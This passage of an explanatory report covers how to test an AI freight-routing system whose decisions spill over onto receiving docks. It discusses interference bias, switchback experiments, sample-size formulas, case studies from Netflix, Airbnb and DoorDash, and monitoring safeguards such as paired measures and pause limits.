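Spang and colleagues' laboratory test of data connections has the same structure as the dock example. Ten applications shared one network link, and each opened either one or two connections. Whatever the split, applications with two connections received data twice as fast as those with one, and both groups had the same share of data sent again. When all ten used two connections, none was faster than when all ten used one, and the share of data sent again had tripled. In the mixed tests, the faster applications had taken capacity from the others, and the extra retransmissions affected both groups equally.

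The same researchers then worked with Netflix, which had capped the data rate of its videos during the pandemic to relieve busy networks. Netflix had two similar links to one internet provider, both congested every evening. Over five days and about 14 million viewing sessions, the researchers capped 95% of sessions on one link and 5% on the other.

Within each link, capped sessions had about 5% lower throughput, the speed at which data arrived, so the cap appeared to worsen congestion in both A/B tests. But compared with uncapped sessions on the second link, throughput on the first was 12% higher for capped sessions and 16% higher for the few uncapped ones. This is the reverse of the dock example, since the cap relieved congestion but the benefit didn't show up in the A/B tests. A freight firm could make the same mistake and abandon a router that shortens the queue by spreading out arrivals,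 because loads routed without it would benefit too.

Similar errors occur in other markets. *Experimental Design in Two-Sided Platforms* (2020) cites an auction experiment in which interference made the estimated effect wrong by a factor of two.

### Assigning whole sites

One solution is to choose at random which docks get the new router, and to use the same router for every load bound for a given dock. Loads from the old and new routers then don't share a queue. Holtz, Lobel and Liskovich (2020) used this idea at Airbnb in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments*. They tested a fee change in two ways at once, assigning some listings individually and others in groups of similar listings. By comparing the results, they estimated that 32.60% of the effect in the individual test was due to interference.

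A chain with 20 distribution centres could pair them by size and utilisation, then randomly choose one centre in each pair to use the AI routing. It would compare the combined freight and receiving cost per pallet, so that freight savings can't hide higher receiving costs.

Twenty sites is a small sample, and good pairs are rare. Netflix had thousands of links worldwide, and only two were suitable for its experiment. Even those weren't identical, because one had 20% more sessions with interrupted playback in the week before the test. The new router can also change conditions at docks in the comparison group if it diverts freight from one dock to another or books carriers that the old router would otherwise use. Neighbouring docks that share freight should therefore be in the same group.

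*Reducing Marketplace Interference Bias Via Shadow Prices* (2022) keeps the ordinary A/B test and corrects the result with the price of the shared capacity. This could take much less work than running a new experiment, but it relies on a linear approximation. In the twenty-truck example, the dock has an unused early slot under the old plan, so the price of another slot is zero, and a correction based on that price would leave the error in place.

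### Switching the whole dock on and off

A firm with one large dock can compare periods instead of sites. In a switchback experiment, it divides the test into periods and flips a coin to decide whether the new or old router plans all the loads in each one. The firm then compares total costs between the two sets of periods.

The difficulty is carry-over, when a decision in one period affects the next. Suppose the firm switches back to the old router after two hours of the bunched plan. Seven truck-hours of the resulting waiting fall in those two hours and the other 16.3 fall later, so the test wrongly attributes 70% of the waiting to the old router. Day-long periods avoid this if the yard is empty each night. They also require the firm to assign routers by arrival date rather than booking date, since a truck that arrives on Tuesday may have been booked the previous Friday.

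Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020), in *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, worked out how often to switch between routers. Frequent switching leaves few periods free of carry-over, while infrequent switching provides few independent comparisons. Their method uses a period only if the same router was also in use for the whole carry-over time before it. They found that, to minimise the worst-case error, the firm should flip a fair coin about once per carry-over time to choose the router, and make the first and last blocks twice as long. If the effects of a decision last two hours, the firm flips every two hours, whether it records data by the hour or the half-hour.

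At a dock where effects last until the next day, one coin flip chooses the router for the first two days, another for the last two, and each day in between gets its own flip. A day is usable only if it has the same router as the day before. On most days the chance of that is even, so a four-week test provides only about 14 usable days.

Underestimating the carry-over time is worse than overestimating it. In one of Bojinov and colleagues' simulations, the true effect was 3 and the carry-over lasted two periods. When they assumed three periods, the estimate was still right on average but its variance was 50% higher, whereas assuming one period gave an average estimate of only about 2. A dock manager who is unsure should therefore assume a longer carry-over.

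Researchers can check the assumption by running two experiments with different carry-over times and comparing the results, but this takes a lot of data. Bojinov and colleagues recommend more than 100 carry-over times for each experiment. In their example, 120 periods were too few to rule out the wrong answer, while 2,010 were enough. With daily periods, an experiment of 2,010 periods would take more than five years.

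### How long a test has to run

A dock that receives 20 trucks a day for four weeks has data on 560 trucks but only 28 days to compare. Pankratev (2026), in *Powerful Switchback Experiments*, a paper from the delivery company DoorDash, gives a formula for the resulting uncertainty. The variance of the estimated effect is approximately

(4*σ*² / *JH*) × [1/*n* + *S*(1 + *v*²)]

where

- *J* is the number of sites and *H* the number of periods;
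- *n* is the average number of loads per site in each period;
- *σ*² is the total variance of the outcome, such as waiting time;
- *S* is the share of that variance that all loads at a site or in a period have in common, for example because of snow or a missing crew;
- *v* measures how unequal the sites and periods are, as the standard deviation of their load counts divided by the average.

Pankratev's example has 20 observations per site and period, an *S* of 20% and a *v* of 1.5. The bracket is then 0.05 + 0.20 × 3.25 = 0.70. For an ordinary A/B test it would be just 0.05, so the switchback needs 14 times as much data for the same precision. (The A/B test would be precise about the wrong quantity.)

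Ten times as many loads per period would lower the bracket only from 0.70 to 0.655. Sites and periods of equal size would lower it to 0.25, and doubling the number of days halves the whole variance. A firm planning a test should therefore add days or docks and leave out any unusually large site, unless that is the site it's worried about. Adjusting for shared conditions, such as the day's staffing, helps more than predicting differences between individual loads. Pankratev's model has no carry-over, so a test at a real dock would need even more data.

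With only a few dozen periods, the usual significance tests can be unreliable. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) points out that firms often have to decide within days or weeks. Bojinov and colleagues describe a test that doesn't depend on a large sample. The analyst keeps the recorded costs fixed, draws thousands of new coin-flip schedules, and calculates the difference between routers under each one. If only 2% of these schedules produce a difference as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

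The firm can also rehearse the whole experiment in its dock simulator, where it knows the true effect. *Choosing Online Experiment Designs under Interference in Ads, Recommendations, and Member-Experience Systems* (2026) does this for websites and explains why no single design should be expected to work best in every setting.

### Switchbacks at DoorDash and Netflix

The published use of switchback testing closest to freight routing is at DoorDash, whose software assigns couriers to restaurant orders. Kastelman and Ramesh (2018), in *Switchback Tests and Randomized Experimentation Under Network Effects at DoorDash*, explain that ordinary A/B tests failed because both groups of customers shared the same couriers. Instead, the company typically chooses the algorithm at random every 30 minutes, separately for each region of roughly a city. It chose the interval and region size after long trials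 in which both groups used the same algorithm, to measure how much results varied by chance.

Kastelman and Ramesh warn that an algorithm that avoids long deliveries can look fast because it leaves them for the other algorithm to finish. A freight router could similarly push badly mixed loads into the next day, when the old router has to send them. DoorDash checks that each algorithm handles its expected share of deliveries. If the new router runs on half the days but moves 45% of the pallets, the firm should restart the test with longer periods. Kastelman and Ramesh describe the method in detail but don't report how much any particular algorithm improved.

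Spang and colleagues tested the switchback design on Netflix data by assembling a switchback from their two links, using the mostly capped link on the first, third and fifth days and the mostly uncapped link on the others. For every measure they compared, the range of uncertainty included the effect from the full experiment. A single switch between Thursday and Friday, by contrast, gave biased results for throughput and two other measures, because the amount people watch changes at weekends. But neither link really switched back and forth, so this check couldn't detect problems from carry-over.

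### Measures on both sides of the gate

The evidence for monitoring after launch is weaker. Published trials of paired measures, pause limits or a named cost owner at receiving docks are hard to find, so these practices are advice rather than tested remedies.

A paired measure puts each freight figure next to the dock figure that the router could worsen to improve it.

| Freight measure | Dock measure to put beside it | Warning sign |
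|---|---|---|
| Freight cost per pallet | Receiving cost per pallet, with overtime | The first falls and the second rises by more |
| Pallets per trailer | Minutes at the door per pallet | Fuller trailers take longer to sort |
| On-time arrivals | Longest queue of the day | Every truck is on time for the same hour |
| Detention fees | Loaded trailers left overnight | Drivers leave promptly but the work stays |

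Both records should carry the same load number, and the router should log who or what set each arrival time and how much the alternatives would have cost. ATRI's detention surveys and the Atlanta audit lacked that information. With it, a manager who finds a three-hour queue on Monday can see which trucks the router moved to that day and how much it saved by moving them.

### Staged rollout and pause limits

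In a staged rollout, the firm raises the new router's share of loads in steps and checks the results at each one. Spang and colleagues treat this as a series of A/B tests. Without interference, the gap between the routers would stay the same at every step and the old router's loads would be unaffected. In the dock example, the gap grows from 0 to 4, 9 and then 12 minutes. The increase in the wait for the old router's loads is a clearer warning, because it goes from 0 to 36 minutes even though those loads are still routed the same way.

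A small pilot may not reveal the problem. At 12.5% of loads, the new router fills the one unused early slot and nobody waits. The best point to stop the rollout is 25%, but the firm can see this only if it adds up waiting across the whole dock at every step.

Rollouts also take weeks, and other things change in that time, so a queue that appears at the 50% step in November may be due to Christmas orders. They also tend to lead teams to reject changes that help only at scale, as Netflix's cap did. A switchback at one dock before the wider rollout can reduce both problems.

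A pause limit is a threshold, agreed in advance, at which the firm stops using the new router. For example, the firm might pause it if more than 10% of trucks wait over two hours on two days in one week. With a limit in Louisville, school leaders would at least have had to override it openly before going ahead with routes they expected to run late. The firm has to keep the old router ready to take over, and it has to set the limit low enough to allow for delay, because trucks already booked will keep arriving after the pause. If the limit is too low, ordinary bad days will trigger it and managers will learn to ignore it.

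Someone also needs the authority to act on a freight saving and a dock cost together. In the twenty-truck example, the cost of waiting may not appear in either the transport budget or the dock budget. A named person responsible for total cost would count it and could pause the router without the transport manager's consent. When the supplier and the receiver are separate companies, their contract has to name that person and specify which records both sides must share.
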